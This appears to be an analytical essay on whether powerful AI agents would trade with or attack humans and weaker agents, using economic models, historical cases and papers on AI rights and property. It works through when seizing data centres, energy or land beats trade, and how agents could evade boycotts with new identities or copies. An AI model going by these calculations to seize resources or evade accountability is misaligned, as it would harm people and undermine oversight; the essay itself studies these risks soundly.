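Both kinds of feature could apply to the same agents in different contests. Decisiveness might be high in a fight for control of networked machines but low in a fight for the buildings that house them, where an attacker has to move guards or robots. An agent that expects to lose a fight over networked machines quickly could keep its valuable assets where attackers can take them only by physical force.

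### Sunlight, ants and settlements

In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, disputed the idea that such AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagined AIs that surround the Sun with solar collectors. Earth covers about 0.000000045 per cent of the sky as seen from the Sun, so the AIs would lose that fraction of the sunlight if they left a gap for it. He compared this to Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion but does not give $77, the same fraction of his wealth, to everyone who could use it.

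Yudkowsky then considered whether humans could buy their sunlight. They would have to use it to make something worth more to the AIs than what the AIs could make with the same light, and the theorem of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that they could. The theorem also assumes that each party continues to exist. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the horse, which could still pull a cart after cars arrived but was not always worth the cost of its hay. The number of horses in the United States fell by more than three-quarters in the half-century after 1914, and people keep many of the remaining horses because they enjoy riding them.

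This is right about the theorem, but it doesn't show that taking the sunlight would be worth the trouble, and the small size of the prize helps the humans here. With an annual discount factor of 0.99, a permanent supply of Earth's sunlight is worth about 1.4 seconds of the AIs' income. If humans could make the AIs lose more than that by seizing it, the AIs would do better to leave the gap. It is unclear whether anyone could impose even that loss on an opponent able to enclose the Sun.

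The argument changes somewhat if the weaker party is an AI agent rather than humanity. An AI agent doesn't need air, farmland or a mild climate, so it could move to a site nobody else wants or run more slowly on less power. But a stronger agent could use the weaker one's processors immediately, so robbing it would bring a better return than robbing humans would.

Katja Grace (2023) disputes the common claim that AIs won't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could live on about $3 worth of sugar a day, and that for $5 it could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, a job for which people charge far more. Ants could also clear pipes and find leaks inside walls. We couldn't get these services by force, since all we can do to ants is kill them and take their crumbs. Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what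 we want, and perhaps because an ant couldn't keep a promise for five minutes, whereas AIs will be able to talk to us.

Grace concedes that ants can do many things we can't, while humans may eventually have nothing comparable to offer an AI. Two AI agents could have the same problem even if they communicated perfectly, because they might have nothing to sell each other. Her point about services is also weaker between AIs. Capturing an ant doesn't make it clean a pipe, but an attacker that captures an AI agent's weights may be able to run them, retrain them and put the agent to work.

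Matthew Barnett of the AI company Mechanize thinks an AI whose goals conflict with ours would more likely negotiate than fight, because fighting usually leaves both sides worse off than a deal does. This argument is sound, but the weaker side could still get very little from a deal. Suppose a strong agent would win 99 per cent of the time and lose 2 per cent of the prize by fighting. It will accept no less than 97 per cent, so the weaker side can keep at most 3 per cent. If the weaker side needs 5 per cent to survive, it will not survive even a peaceful settlement.

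### Furs and land in North America

Europeans and Native Americans traded and fought a great deal. Native hunters supplied beaver pelts and deerskins that colonists could not easily get themselves, and for a time Massachusetts accepted wampum, strings of shell beads, as legal money. The fur trade lasted more than two centuries. The traders needed the hunters' skill and knowledge of the country, which they could not have gained by driving the hunters away.

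In the 1830s the United States expelled most of the Cherokee from Georgia and the surrounding region, where many of them farmed and traded with their neighbours, and where prospectors had recently found gold. The Cherokee could have gone on selling their produce for generations, but the Georgians valued the land more than this trade, and settlers could farm it without its owners.

Yudkowsky used this case, remarking that Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on. The expulsion of the Cherokee fits his argument well. The fur trade fits Grace's, since it continued where Europeans wanted something that only a willing partner could provide. But the obstacle to trade that she identifies is a lack of communication, and in both cases the two sides could communicate. The Cherokee had a written language, a newspaper and a constitution, and were fully able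 to negotiate.

The settlement view also has some support. The United States ratified more than 350 treaties with Native nations, many of which transferred land in return for payment. These were bargains, but the United States increasingly set the terms, and it broke many of the treaties when it wanted more land. Sometimes trade alone led to land transfers. In 1773, Creek and Cherokee leaders gave up more than two million acres in Georgia to clear debts to deerskin traders.

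In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney attribute the shift from negotiation to war between American settlers and Native Americans to a change in who fought and who paid for it. Settlers who had to do their own fighting often preferred to negotiate. Once the United States had a standing army, taxpayers elsewhere paid much of the cost, and fighting became more common. An AI agent would have the same reason to stop bargaining if its operator, insurer or government paid for its attacks.

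Epidemics killed so many Native Americans that the balance of strength shifted for reasons unrelated to trade or policy, so this history is an imperfect test of any of the three views. It still suggests asking what an attacker would want from an AI agent. An agent valued for its power station is like the Cherokee farmer, while one valued for a skill that an attacker can't extract is closer to the trapper, as long as the skill remains scarce.

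### What a conqueror can hold

Twentieth-century occupations show that conquering an advanced economy can pay, contrary to Norman Angell's claim that it yields nothing. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, examined Germany's occupations in the two world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr after the first, the Japanese empire and Soviet economic relations with Eastern Europe. He found that ruthless invaders could exploit industrial societies by suppressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. Development made this easier, because people in modern economies have more to lose and an occupier has more ways to pressure them. Conquest paid badly when the occupier was unwilling to be harsh, put strategy before profit or had too little time.

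He conservatively estimated that a conquered country is worth half as much economically as a committed ally. A state that can put 30 per cent of its own output into a war would therefore gain 15 per cent of the conquered country's output each year. If the two economies are the same size, that is about ten times the 1.4 per cent of income that the United States might have lost by ending all its trade in 2000. The 15 per cent figure leaves out the cost of the invasion and the risk of defeat, and Germany lost both of the wars in question.

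A conqueror that can load its own software onto a captured data centre might get nearly full use of it, well above Liberman's figure of one half, because it doesn't need workers to cooperate as the occupier of a factory does. The supply of spare parts may limit the gain more than resistance does. Suppose nobody will sell chips to the attacker and a tenth of the captured processors fail each year. With a discount factor of 0.95, the data centre is then worth 6.9 years of its initial output, compared with 20 if the attacker could keep it in repair. The refusal to sell would therefore cut the data centre's value to the attacker by about two-thirds.

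Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used changes in world prices, which the fighting in any one town did not cause, to compare the effects of different kinds of wealth during Colombia's civil war. When coffee prices fell sharply in the 1990s, wages fell more and violence rose more in municipalities that grew more coffee. When oil prices rose, local government revenue and violence both rose in the oil region. Dube and Vargas found the same pattern in six other agricultural and natural resource sectors.

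Growing coffee takes a lot of labour, so a high price makes honest work more attractive than joining an armed group. This is the opportunity cost effect. Oil takes more capital and fewer workers, so a high price mainly increases the revenue available to steal. This is the rapacity effect. A richer economy can be more peaceful or more violent, depending on who receives the extra income and how easily others can take it.

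For AI agents, a change in a single price could produce both effects. If computing time becomes more expensive, an agent that spends a thousand hours of it on an attack gives up more income from honest work, but the data centre it hopes to seize is also worth more. The rapacity effect would probably be larger, because the attack takes hours and the captured machines would run for years. Higher prices for services that an agent can't be forced to perform should be safer, since they raise the value of honest work without raising the value of what an attacker could seize.

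### Why an unpunishable AI might take less than everything

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks what would restrain an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. His AI wants zinc, which humans own. If humans can punish theft, and would find it worthwhile to do so, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then supposes the AI is too strong to punish, and considers how humans could still limit its theft.

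In one version humans cannot escape, and the AI chooses once and for all how to treat them. If it takes everything it can, it gets S in the first period but only s in each later one, because people stop producing what they expect to lose. If it leaves them enough to make production worthwhile, it gets T every period. Trade brings it E. Thompson assumes that S > T > s > E, so the AI never trades, and limited taking is at least as good as taking everything when

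T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

This simplifies to δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s). With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 10, the discount factor must be at least 70/90, or about 0.78.

| Discount factor | Value of limited taking | Value of taking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 110 |
| 0.78 | 136 | 135 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 190 |

At 0.9, nobody fights, but the AI takes 30 in every period and pays nothing. Thompson, following the economist Mancur Olson, compares the AI to a rational autocrat. Olson argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a country has an interest in its prosperity. Thompson adds that such an AI might even commit to a fixed tax rate to encourage more production.

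The same inequality also applies if humans can move to a rival AI's territory. The local AI then takes less from them so that they stay. AI victims could flee much faster than people, but they would have to leave their processors behind, and the attacker might be satisfied with those.

A digital AI has no natural lifespan, so Thompson expects it to be patient, but it may still lose control of its territory. If it has only a 70 per cent chance of keeping that territory from one period to the next, its effective discount factor can't exceed 0.7, and with these numbers it takes everything now. Strong rivals could protect the weak by offering them refuge, but they could also ruin them by making every ruler's hold insecure, which gives rulers more reason to take everything now.

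Patience restrains the AI here, whereas it led the agent to fight in the comparison of trade with attack. The difference is what happens to the prize after it is seized. Zinc production collapses when its producers lose everything, so s is smaller than T. A solar farm keeps producing power for whoever controls it. If the AI can run the captured assets with its own machines and get 40 a period from them, s exceeds T, and the AI does better by seizing them at any discount factor below 1. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that human output is valuable because the AI's own computing power has better uses. That argument fails if the land and energy that sustain the producers also have better uses.

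### Payment in advance

Thompson's hardest case is an AI that expects only one chance to take anything. Humans move first. If they build up a large stock of zinc, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough for their own use, the AI would gain s by stealing, which is then less than I, the value of ignoring them. It can get more than I only by paying for zinc they haven't made yet, which is worth E when it arrives. If β is the discount factor for the delay, the AI pays in advance when βE ≥ I. For example, if E = 50 and I = 40, β must be at least 0.8. Thompson takes the idea from Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

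This is real trade, and it works because nobody can steal what hasn't been produced yet. A weaker AI agent could do the same by leaving its capacity idle until a customer paid. It would be safest selling future work that depends on its own cooperation. The method would not protect an existing stock of chips, and it would fail against an attacker that could seize the agent and run it without its consent.

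Each of these restraints relies on the strong agent wanting something that others have yet to produce, and a self-sufficient agent doesn't. Thompson writes that such an AI would have "little reason to steal", though it might still do great harm through side effects such as pollution. He suggests that humans could bribe it to be careful. But an agent that has no use for its neighbours' products can still want their land, metal or electricity. Production strikes and flight would not hurt it, because the resources would remain, and a bribe would have to be something it could not more easily make or take for itself.

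The neighbours can still inflict losses on an agent that takes a site, but if the agent is patient, those losses must be very large to outweigh its gain. With a 90 per cent chance of success and a discount factor of 0.99, a site that yields 1 per period is worth fighting for if the agent's losses from the fight are less than 90.

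## Can contracts and shared property rules restrain the strong?

An agent too weak to make attacking it unprofitable may still be safe if others punish the attacker. A court can punish an agent that breaks a contract, and owners who fear for their own property can punish an agent that robs someone else. Two recent proposals for peace between humans and AIs rely on these ideas, and parts of each work differently when every party is an AI.

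### A game of attack and a game of trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Their argument starts from a single encounter in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. An attacker tries to disable its victim permanently, because a survivor could strike back. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the other side's mirror them.

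| | The other side attacks | The other side ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Ignore | 0 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. They therefore both attack and each get 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

A contract not to attack would not help, since a successful attacker would leave no court to sue in. But courts can enforce small bargains. Salib and Goldstein imagine a buyer who values some goods at 6 and could pay 3 for them. Without a court, each side does better by cheating, so they make no deal and each gets 1. If a court makes cheaters pay damages, cheating earns only 2, so both keep the bargain and earn 3 each.

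Finally, Salib and Goldstein let the two sides choose repeatedly between attacking and making a small bargain. An attack ends the game, while a bargain lets both sides trade again. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than an attack would have brought. They conclude that trade beats fighting and that each side can believe the other's promise to keep trading.

They have less faith in a right not to be deleted on its own, because it helps the weaker side only at the stronger side's expense. If humans exploit an AI that doesn't resist, the humans start with a payoff of 5,000 and the AI with nothing. The humans must give up more than 1,000 for the AI to prefer obedience to fighting, and keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone. They can do both if they start with 5,000, but not with 3,999. The same limit would apply to a strong AI agent that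 merely promised to spare a weak one.

### Why 1,667 rounds may not be enough

The count of 1,667 rounds is calculated without discounting, so a payoff in the last round is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would "simply mean more iterations were required", but that is true only of very patient agents. With a discount factor of δ, endless trade at 3 a round is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Trade overtakes attack after 3,583 rounds if δ is 0.9995, but never does if δ is 0.999, because endless trade is then worth only 3,000.

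How demanding 0.9994 is depends on the length of a round. For an agent with an annual discount factor of 0.95, a bargain worth 3 every day adds up to about 21,000, and one every week to about 3,000. Splitting the same business into smaller bargains adds nothing to its value, even if agents are fast enough to trade every second. The value depends on how much the trade brings in per year, which must be at least 250 to outweigh a prize of 5,000 at that discount factor.

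The model also oddly sets an attacker's total at 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if it lost everything it had earned from trade. In a three-round version in the appendix, an attack brings 10 and each round of trade brings 4, so three rounds of trade bring 12 and both sides keep trading. But an agent that traded twice, kept the 8 it had earned and then attacked would have 18. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge elsewhere that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end. An agent that knew which round was the last would attack then, and its partner would expect this and attack earlier.

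The model understates the return from peaceful trade because the combined game counts only what the two sides earn from their bargains. In the first game, two sides that left each other alone kept 3,000 each. If they also keep that 3,000 in the combined game, trade has to add only 2,000 to match an attack, and a discount factor above 0.9985 is enough.

### Gains without assurance

Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because an agent that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade. Salib and Goldstein recognise this and compare the game to a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if each trusts the others to stay at their posts.

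An agent needs less trust in its partner when trade is worth more. Suppose it thinks its partner will either attack now or trade permanently. If trade is worth V, the agent should trade only if the probability that its partner will trade is above 1,000/(V − 4,000).

| Discount factor | Value of endless trade | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9990 | 3,000 | Trade never pays |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 50% |
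| 0.9997 | 10,000 | 17% |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 4% |

Trade is worth 5,001 after 1,667 undiscounted rounds, and at that value an agent would need to be 99.9 per cent sure of its partner. Gains from trade that barely exceed the value of an attack therefore do almost nothing to keep the peace between agents that distrust each other.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could create this trust by granting AI systems rights early, while humans could still dominate them at little risk. Humans would be giving something up, which would show that they meant to cooperate. Two AI agents of equal strength have no period when one can safely be this generous. But they may need less reassurance to begin with, because the main reason Salib and Goldstein give for a first strike is that one side owns the other or can legally switch it off, and neither agent has that power.

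A human court might also be more neutral between two AI agents than between an AI and a human. But it would still need to be able to collect damages from the loser. If the stronger agent could disable the court, their contract would not protect either agent.

### Where the argument for contracts runs out

Salib and Goldstein's argument that contracts would restrain AIs covers only systems of moderate power, which might win a war with humans but would risk heavy losses. Contracts would not restrain an AI that could win with trivial losses and had nothing to gain from trade. Salib and Goldstein think such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful. It would need weapons that worked before anyone could respond, even by destroying the resources it hoped to seize.

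They also rely on comparative advantage, but whether it favors trade depends on which resource is scarce. If an AI is short of computing power, it can gain by hiring people to maintain its servers, because people don't run on AI chips. If it is short of energy, which people also need, it does better by taking the energy and doing the work itself. A weaker AI agent needs both energy and chips, so hiring it would mean supporting a competitor for whichever of the two the stronger agent lacks. The weaker agent would be safer if it ran on old chips that the stronger one didn't want, or if it used the scarce resource so well that hiring it saved more than it consumed.

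Trade can also fund an attack. An AI of moderate power might use its earnings to buy weapons or improve itself until it no longer had a reason to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight, and base penalties on how much a violation helped an AI gain that kind of power. They would also deny AIs comprehensive privacy rights and the right to copy themselves without oversight.

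They worry about copying because many copies that share a goal and can coordinate would act as a single party, and they accept that contract rights might then stop working. In a market of AI agents, a thousand apparent traders could be one trader with a thousand accounts. Deals between those accounts would give that trader no reason to keep the peace with outsiders, however much trade appeared in the records.

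### Why spare a neighbour that has nothing to sell?

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that an AI that owned property would have a reason to protect the property of others, even someone who produced nothing. If strong AIs robbed humans, other owners would fear that they were next. They would work and invest less, so even the robbers would find less to buy.

Assadi's example is Alaska, whose private and state-owned wealth he puts at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because seizing that wealth would ruin confidence in property everywhere.

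He also points to Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. The First World War and a civil war caused some of that decline. The case is also a poor match for the danger he has in mind, because the Bolsheviks took property from almost everyone who had any, while strong AIs might rob only one group.

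Seizing property from one group has not always frightened other owners. American settlers kept buying land and building farms after the United States expelled the Cherokee. Assadi replies that the expulsion hurt the United States, because other tribes became less willing to negotiate and the wars with them grew worse. But the tribes that lost trust were the ones that could expect the same treatment. The settlers knew their own property was safe, and a group of strong AI agents might likewise know that taking property from weaker owners would not endanger their own.

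### Property for some agents only

Assadi sees secure property as a convention that holds because everyone expects everyone else to respect it. Strong AIs would abandon it only if they could agree on a different rule that served them better. He considers three alternatives.

One is a world in which a single superintelligence owns everything, so it has no fellow owners to alarm. Assadi thinks this could happen only if AI improved itself very fast, with progress accelerating through better software alone before many more chips could be built. He gives that a 5 to 10 per cent chance. Otherwise, he expects different AIs to join the economy gradually while people still do some of the work. By the time human labour is worthless, the AIs will own a great deal under existing law and will have reason to keep that law.

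Another option protects only agents with superhuman coordination. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people but still to face private information and broken promises. He adds that unequal skill doesn't usually lead to robbery when both parties live under the same law. For example, Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't take his property. This comparison assumes that the weaker party is protected, as the ice cream seller is, by police and courts that the stronger party doesn't control.

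The last alternative is a system that protects only AIs' property. Assadi sees no reason why the line should separate humans from AIs rather than one mixed coalition from another, although he thinks that denying AIs rights would make the human-AI line more natural. In a market without humans, the agents might instead protect only models from certain developers, or only models that still earned more than they cost to run.

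In the interview, Filan pressed that last possibility, that strong AIs could agree to cut out only those that do nothing useful, leaving working AIs with little to fear. Assadi answered that today's working AIs will be obsolete one day and will want to keep their savings. That answer holds only if progress continues and agents care what happens to them after they stop being useful. An agent whose developer could upgrade it indefinitely might not expect to become obsolete.

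Assadi also suggested that weaker AIs might respond to a seizure with something like a general strike. In the case he and Filan discussed, the strongest AIs do 60 per cent of the work and weaker ones do the rest. If the strongest AIs rob those who do no work, the weaker ones demand higher pay or stop working. Filan objected that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers.

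Assadi's first reply was that AIs expecting an attack could wreck their own data centre, and that computers are easier to wreck than land. The second was that small models might remain the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, so a conqueror would have to replace them with more small models. That is a reason to expect the jobs to survive, but not the agents that hold them. The first reply is better, but Filan pointed out that owners would protect their computers more carefully as the machines became more valuable.

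Filan also asked why fear of stronger AIs doesn't make people stop killing pigs. Assadi said that pigs don't respect a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them. He expects AIs to think about their successors from the start. Filan noted that even most people who work on the dangers of AI are not vegetarians. Foreseeing a stronger successor is evidently not enough to make people set it a good example, perhaps because each person doubts that their own conduct will change what the successor does.

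AI agents would face that doubt too. Suppose that twenty strong agents share a market with many weaker workers and one useless agent that owns assets worth 1. If one of the twenty seizes those assets, the workers charge more to cover the risk of being next, which costs the strong agents 4 in total. Subtracting the 1 that was seized, the group loses 3. But the thief keeps the full 1 and pays only a twentieth of the cost, or 0.2, so it gains 0.8. Assadi shows why the group should want secure property, but each member will respect it only if the others also make theft unprofitable.

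### How merchants punished cheats and rulers

Medieval merchants often had to enforce contracts without a state to help them. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), the economic historian Avner Greif studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily have sold the goods and kept the money. According to Greif, members of the group hired only one another, and none would hire an agent who had cheated any member until he paid compensation.

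Even a merchant whom a dishonest agent had not harmed had a selfish reason to refuse to hire him. Agents stayed honest because they expected to lose well-paid work if they cheated. An agent whom everyone else already refused to hire had little future work to lose, so a merchant would have had to pay him more than an agent with a clean record to keep him honest.

Historians disagree about how much this system mattered. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that the surviving letters show very few collective boycotts and that the Maghribis also used courts. Greif defended his reading in a reply the same year. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the case is weaker evidence that trade can work without a state, because reputation was working alongside the law.

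In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (1994), Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast studied the harder case of a trading town's ruler who could rob visiting merchants, none of whom could stop him alone. Suppose the ruler could seize goods worth 10 from one merchant, whose future visits are worth only 0.1 a year to him because others would take over most of the business. With a discount factor of 0.9, he loses a present value of 0.9 if only the victim stays away, so he robs the merchant. If all the merchants stay away and he loses revenue of 200 a year, the robbery costs him 1,800.

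But a boycott gives merchants a reason to break it. Once most have left, the few who return are very valuable to the town, and the ruler can offer them excellent terms. Greif and his co-authors argue that merchant guilds solved this problem by punishing members who broke a boycott. In 1358 the Hanseatic League, an association of mostly German trading towns, cut off trade with Flanders and threatened to expel anyone who disobeyed. Bruges offered privileges to towns that would trade with it, but Cologne, a League member, refused. Bruges came to terms in 1360.

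An AI agent that ran a data centre or payment system for weaker agents would be much like that ruler. It could seize one customer's funds and barely notice losing that customer's business, but it might not survive losing all its customers. Software could help the customers act together by stopping their payments automatically after a proven theft, so that none of them had to decide whether to accept a tempting offer from the thief. Like a production strike, this would not restrain an agent that no longer needed its customers.

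### Boycotting an agent that can change its name

A boycott also requires merchants to recognise the cheat when he comes back. The Maghribis knew one another's families and wrote to each other constantly. An AI agent can open a new account, move to another server or send a copy of itself that has no track record.

Suppose that cheating brings 50 at once and that a good reputation brings an extra 10 a round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reputation's future earnings are worth 90, so a permanent boycott deters cheating. But a cheat that can return at once under a new name loses nothing. The market could deter it by making every newcomer work for eight rounds without the extra 10, since a returning cheat would then lose just over 51, but honest newcomers would lose the same amount. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick named this loss in the title of their 2001 paper, "The Social Cost of Cheap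 Pseudonyms."

A software agent could get round even this by taking a thousand names through probation at the same time and using them up one by one. The computer scientist John Douceur described in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) how a single party can usually pose as many parties when no trusted authority certifies identities. A deposit of more than 50 for each name would be a better defence than probation, since an agent can't copy money, but the market would then need someone trustworthy to hold the deposits.

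Hidden attacks weaken boycotts further because the victim of an intrusion, unlike someone who hires a dishonest agent, may not know whom to blame. In the example, the threat of losing 90 deters a theft of 50 only if the chance of identifying the thief is above 56 per cent. Blaming the wrong agent is also dangerous, because an attacker could plant evidence against a rival and so cause a boycott that ruins it.

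Copying can also make reputation more powerful. When one copy cheats, partners can infer something about the others, as they can when one copy makes a concession in bargaining. Partners could boycott every copy, which would give a developer with ten thousand copies at work a strong reason to keep each one honest. But a boycott of every copy would be unfair to an operator whose copy had different instructions, and a competitor could trigger one by making a single copy misbehave.

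Medieval towns used a similar rule. In *History Lessons* (2006), Greif describes how a court could seize the goods of any merchant from a town if a fellow townsman had failed to pay a debt. This let strangers trade, because a lender needed to know only where a borrower came from. The system declined as towns grew and people found it easier to lie about their origins. AI agents might lie about their weights just as easily unless their hardware can certify which model it is running.

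An agent would find its hardware harder to change than any other part of its identity. An attacker can discard its name in a second, but its chip and power suppliers would still know where they deliver. These suppliers could boycott an attacker more effectively than any group of software traders could, if they learned who was behind the attack and did not let the attacker rent the same machines through somebody else.

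## Does trade in knowledge create lasting dependence?

A supplier of knowledge may lose its leverage over an agent after the first sale, whereas a supplier of chips, electricity or steel keeps it because the agent has to keep buying. An agent that buys the design of a better battery, for example, can build as many batteries as it likes without buying the design again.

Economists call a design a nonrival good. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) defines a purely nonrival good as one whose use by one party in no way limits its use by another, and a purely rival good as one that nobody else can use while its owner is using it. In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make it. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and 100 more workers, but it can use the same design.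 If it also doubled the engineering time and got a 30-megabyte drive, it would produce three times as much storage as at first.

Romer treated excludability, the owner's ability to keep others from using a good, as a separate matter. A firm that sold its drives for only what each one cost to make would never recover its engineering costs, so it pays for research only if it can charge more. It can charge more only while competitors can't freely copy the design. The same is true of an AI agent that sells knowledge, and once others can copy what it sells, it has little income from trade to lose by fighting.

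### What a buyer loses when discoveries stop arriving

The buyer may still need the seller's next discovery. Suppose the seller makes n discoveries a year and immediately sells each one to the buyer, a rival agent. Each is worth v a year to the buyer, which would otherwise need L years to copy it or find it independently. If the trade stops, the buyer keeps what it has bought but misses new discoveries. After L years it is n × L discoveries behind, and it stays that far behind because it then acquires old discoveries as fast as the seller makes new ones. From then on it loses n × L × v a year.

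The table uses v = 1.

| Discoveries per year | Time to copy | Loss in the first year | Yearly loss after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 year | 6 | 12 |
| 12 | 4 months | 3.3 | 4 |
| 12 | 1 month | 0.96 | 1 |
| 36 | 4 months | 10 | 12 |
| 0 | Any | 0 | 0 |

These figures leave out the price the rival pays. That price moves part of the trade's value to the seller, but in the earlier bargaining example the risk of war depended only on the trade's combined value to both agents.

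An agent that knows a great deal but discovers nothing new can't keep its customers dependent on it. If discovery and copying both become three times as fast, the yearly loss stays at 12 but arrives sooner. Faster research therefore doesn't weaken the tie by itself, but the tie does weaken if copying speeds up more than discovery.

Like a cut in chip supplies, this loss builds up so slowly that it does little to deter a quick attack. With twelve discoveries a year, each taking four months to copy, the rival loses only about 0.04 in the first month. If it had given up electricity worth 4 a year instead, it would lose 0.33 in that month, eight times as much.

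### Why knowledge is hard to sell

Even a seller with a long lead may struggle to get paid. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a buyer doesn't know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and then "he has in effect acquired it without cost". He suggested that buyers might base their offers on the average value of similar information in the past. Suppose half the designs on offer are worth 10 and half are worthless. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 5, so a seller that could earn 6 by using a good design itself won't sell it, and only the worthless designs will remain for sale.

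Arrow argued that without legal protection, a discoverer can keep a monopoly on information only by using it rather than selling it. But even using the information reveals some of it. If tests show that one metal resists heat, a competitor may examine related metals and benefit from the discovery without buying it.

Arrow also observed that any single buyer can destroy the seller's monopoly by making copies. Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2020), in *Reselling Information*, worked out what this does to the price. In their example, one seller has information worth 1 to each of two buyers. Pairs meet at random and split the gains from each deal equally. If buyers can't resell, each pays a half and the seller earns 1. If they can, the second buyer has two possible sellers, and its price falls to

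i/(2i + m)

where i is the yearly discount rate and m is how often each pair meets in a year. With a discount rate of 5 per cent and one meeting a year, the second buyer pays 4.5 per cent of what the information is worth. With one meeting a month, it pays 0.4 per cent. AI agents that could deal with each other every second would pay almost nothing.

Buyers who expect this would rather wait than buy first, so the first price can collapse too. Without some further mechanism, the seller does best by refusing to sell to anyone except one chosen buyer until that buyer has paid a half. With 100 buyers, the seller would then earn 1 per cent of what it could have earned if buyers couldn't resell.

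Resale reduces dependence for buyers as well. An agent at war with the discoverer could buy the same discoveries second-hand, for very little, from any customer still on good terms with it.

### Prepaying, forgetting and renting

Ali and colleagues also found a way for the seller to get its money back. With two buyers, the seller first sells a worthless token to one of them for about a half. It then sells the information to the other buyer, again for a half, and the token holder gets the information afterwards for almost nothing. The token is worth buying because whoever lacks it must pay the full price. The seller doesn't release the information early because doing so would lose it the remaining payments.

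The seller earns as much this way as under a ban on resale, but only if every buyer expects the scheme to run as planned. Buyers also pay before they see the information. This causes no trouble in the model because everyone knows what the information is worth, but it would make Arrow's problem worse between agents that don't know.

Alternatively, the seller can let the buyer see the idea first and threaten to retaliate if the buyer doesn't pay. Ali and colleagues mention a 1994 proposal by Anton and Yao in which the seller commits to sell the idea to the buyer's competitors if the buyer steals it.

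Software, unlike people, can be made to forget what it has read. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated market in which AI agents bought passages from 725 research papers to answer questions. A buying agent saw each passage in full, along with its price, and the system erased any passage it declined from the agent's memory. GPT-4 chose only the passage known to contain the answer about 17 per cent more often when it could read the passages than when it saw just the titles. The increase was about 18 per cent for Llama 2 and under 5 per cent for GPT-3.5. When Llama 2 agents bought passages without reading them first, their answers stopped improving once they had spent about $50 in market credits.

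The market could make the buying agents forget information because it controlled them. A rival that inspects a design on its own computers can keep a secret copy, so two AI agents would need a neutral host that both trusted. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) describes a further problem in which a buyer reads everything on offer but still lacks related information that would change its value. For example, an agent may overvalue a design because it hasn't heard about a failed test.

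Prepayment and forgetting help the seller get paid, which gives it a reason to keep the peace, but they don't give the buyer a reason to return after the purchase. Selling access to knowledge does give the buyer that reason. AI companies usually keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and charge customers for using them, so a customer that wants more answers must keep paying. This makes selling knowledge more like selling steel, except that every answer reveals a little of the skill that produced it.

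### How long do leads last?

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes large-scale copying of this kind. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, and companies routinely do it with their own models. Anthropic alleged that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had done it to its Claude models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

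This account comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls that would hold them back. Anthropic did not report how much the answers had improved the other companies' models. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusations in *Fortune*, placed them in a long debate over where fraud ends and standard practice begins.

If the account is right, MiniMax's quick switch suggests that a copier still depends on the original. MiniMax came back within a day because it had more to learn from the new model. An agent that relied on copying a rival would therefore lose something by destroying that rival. But the rival would gain little from such a customer and might prefer to be rid of it.

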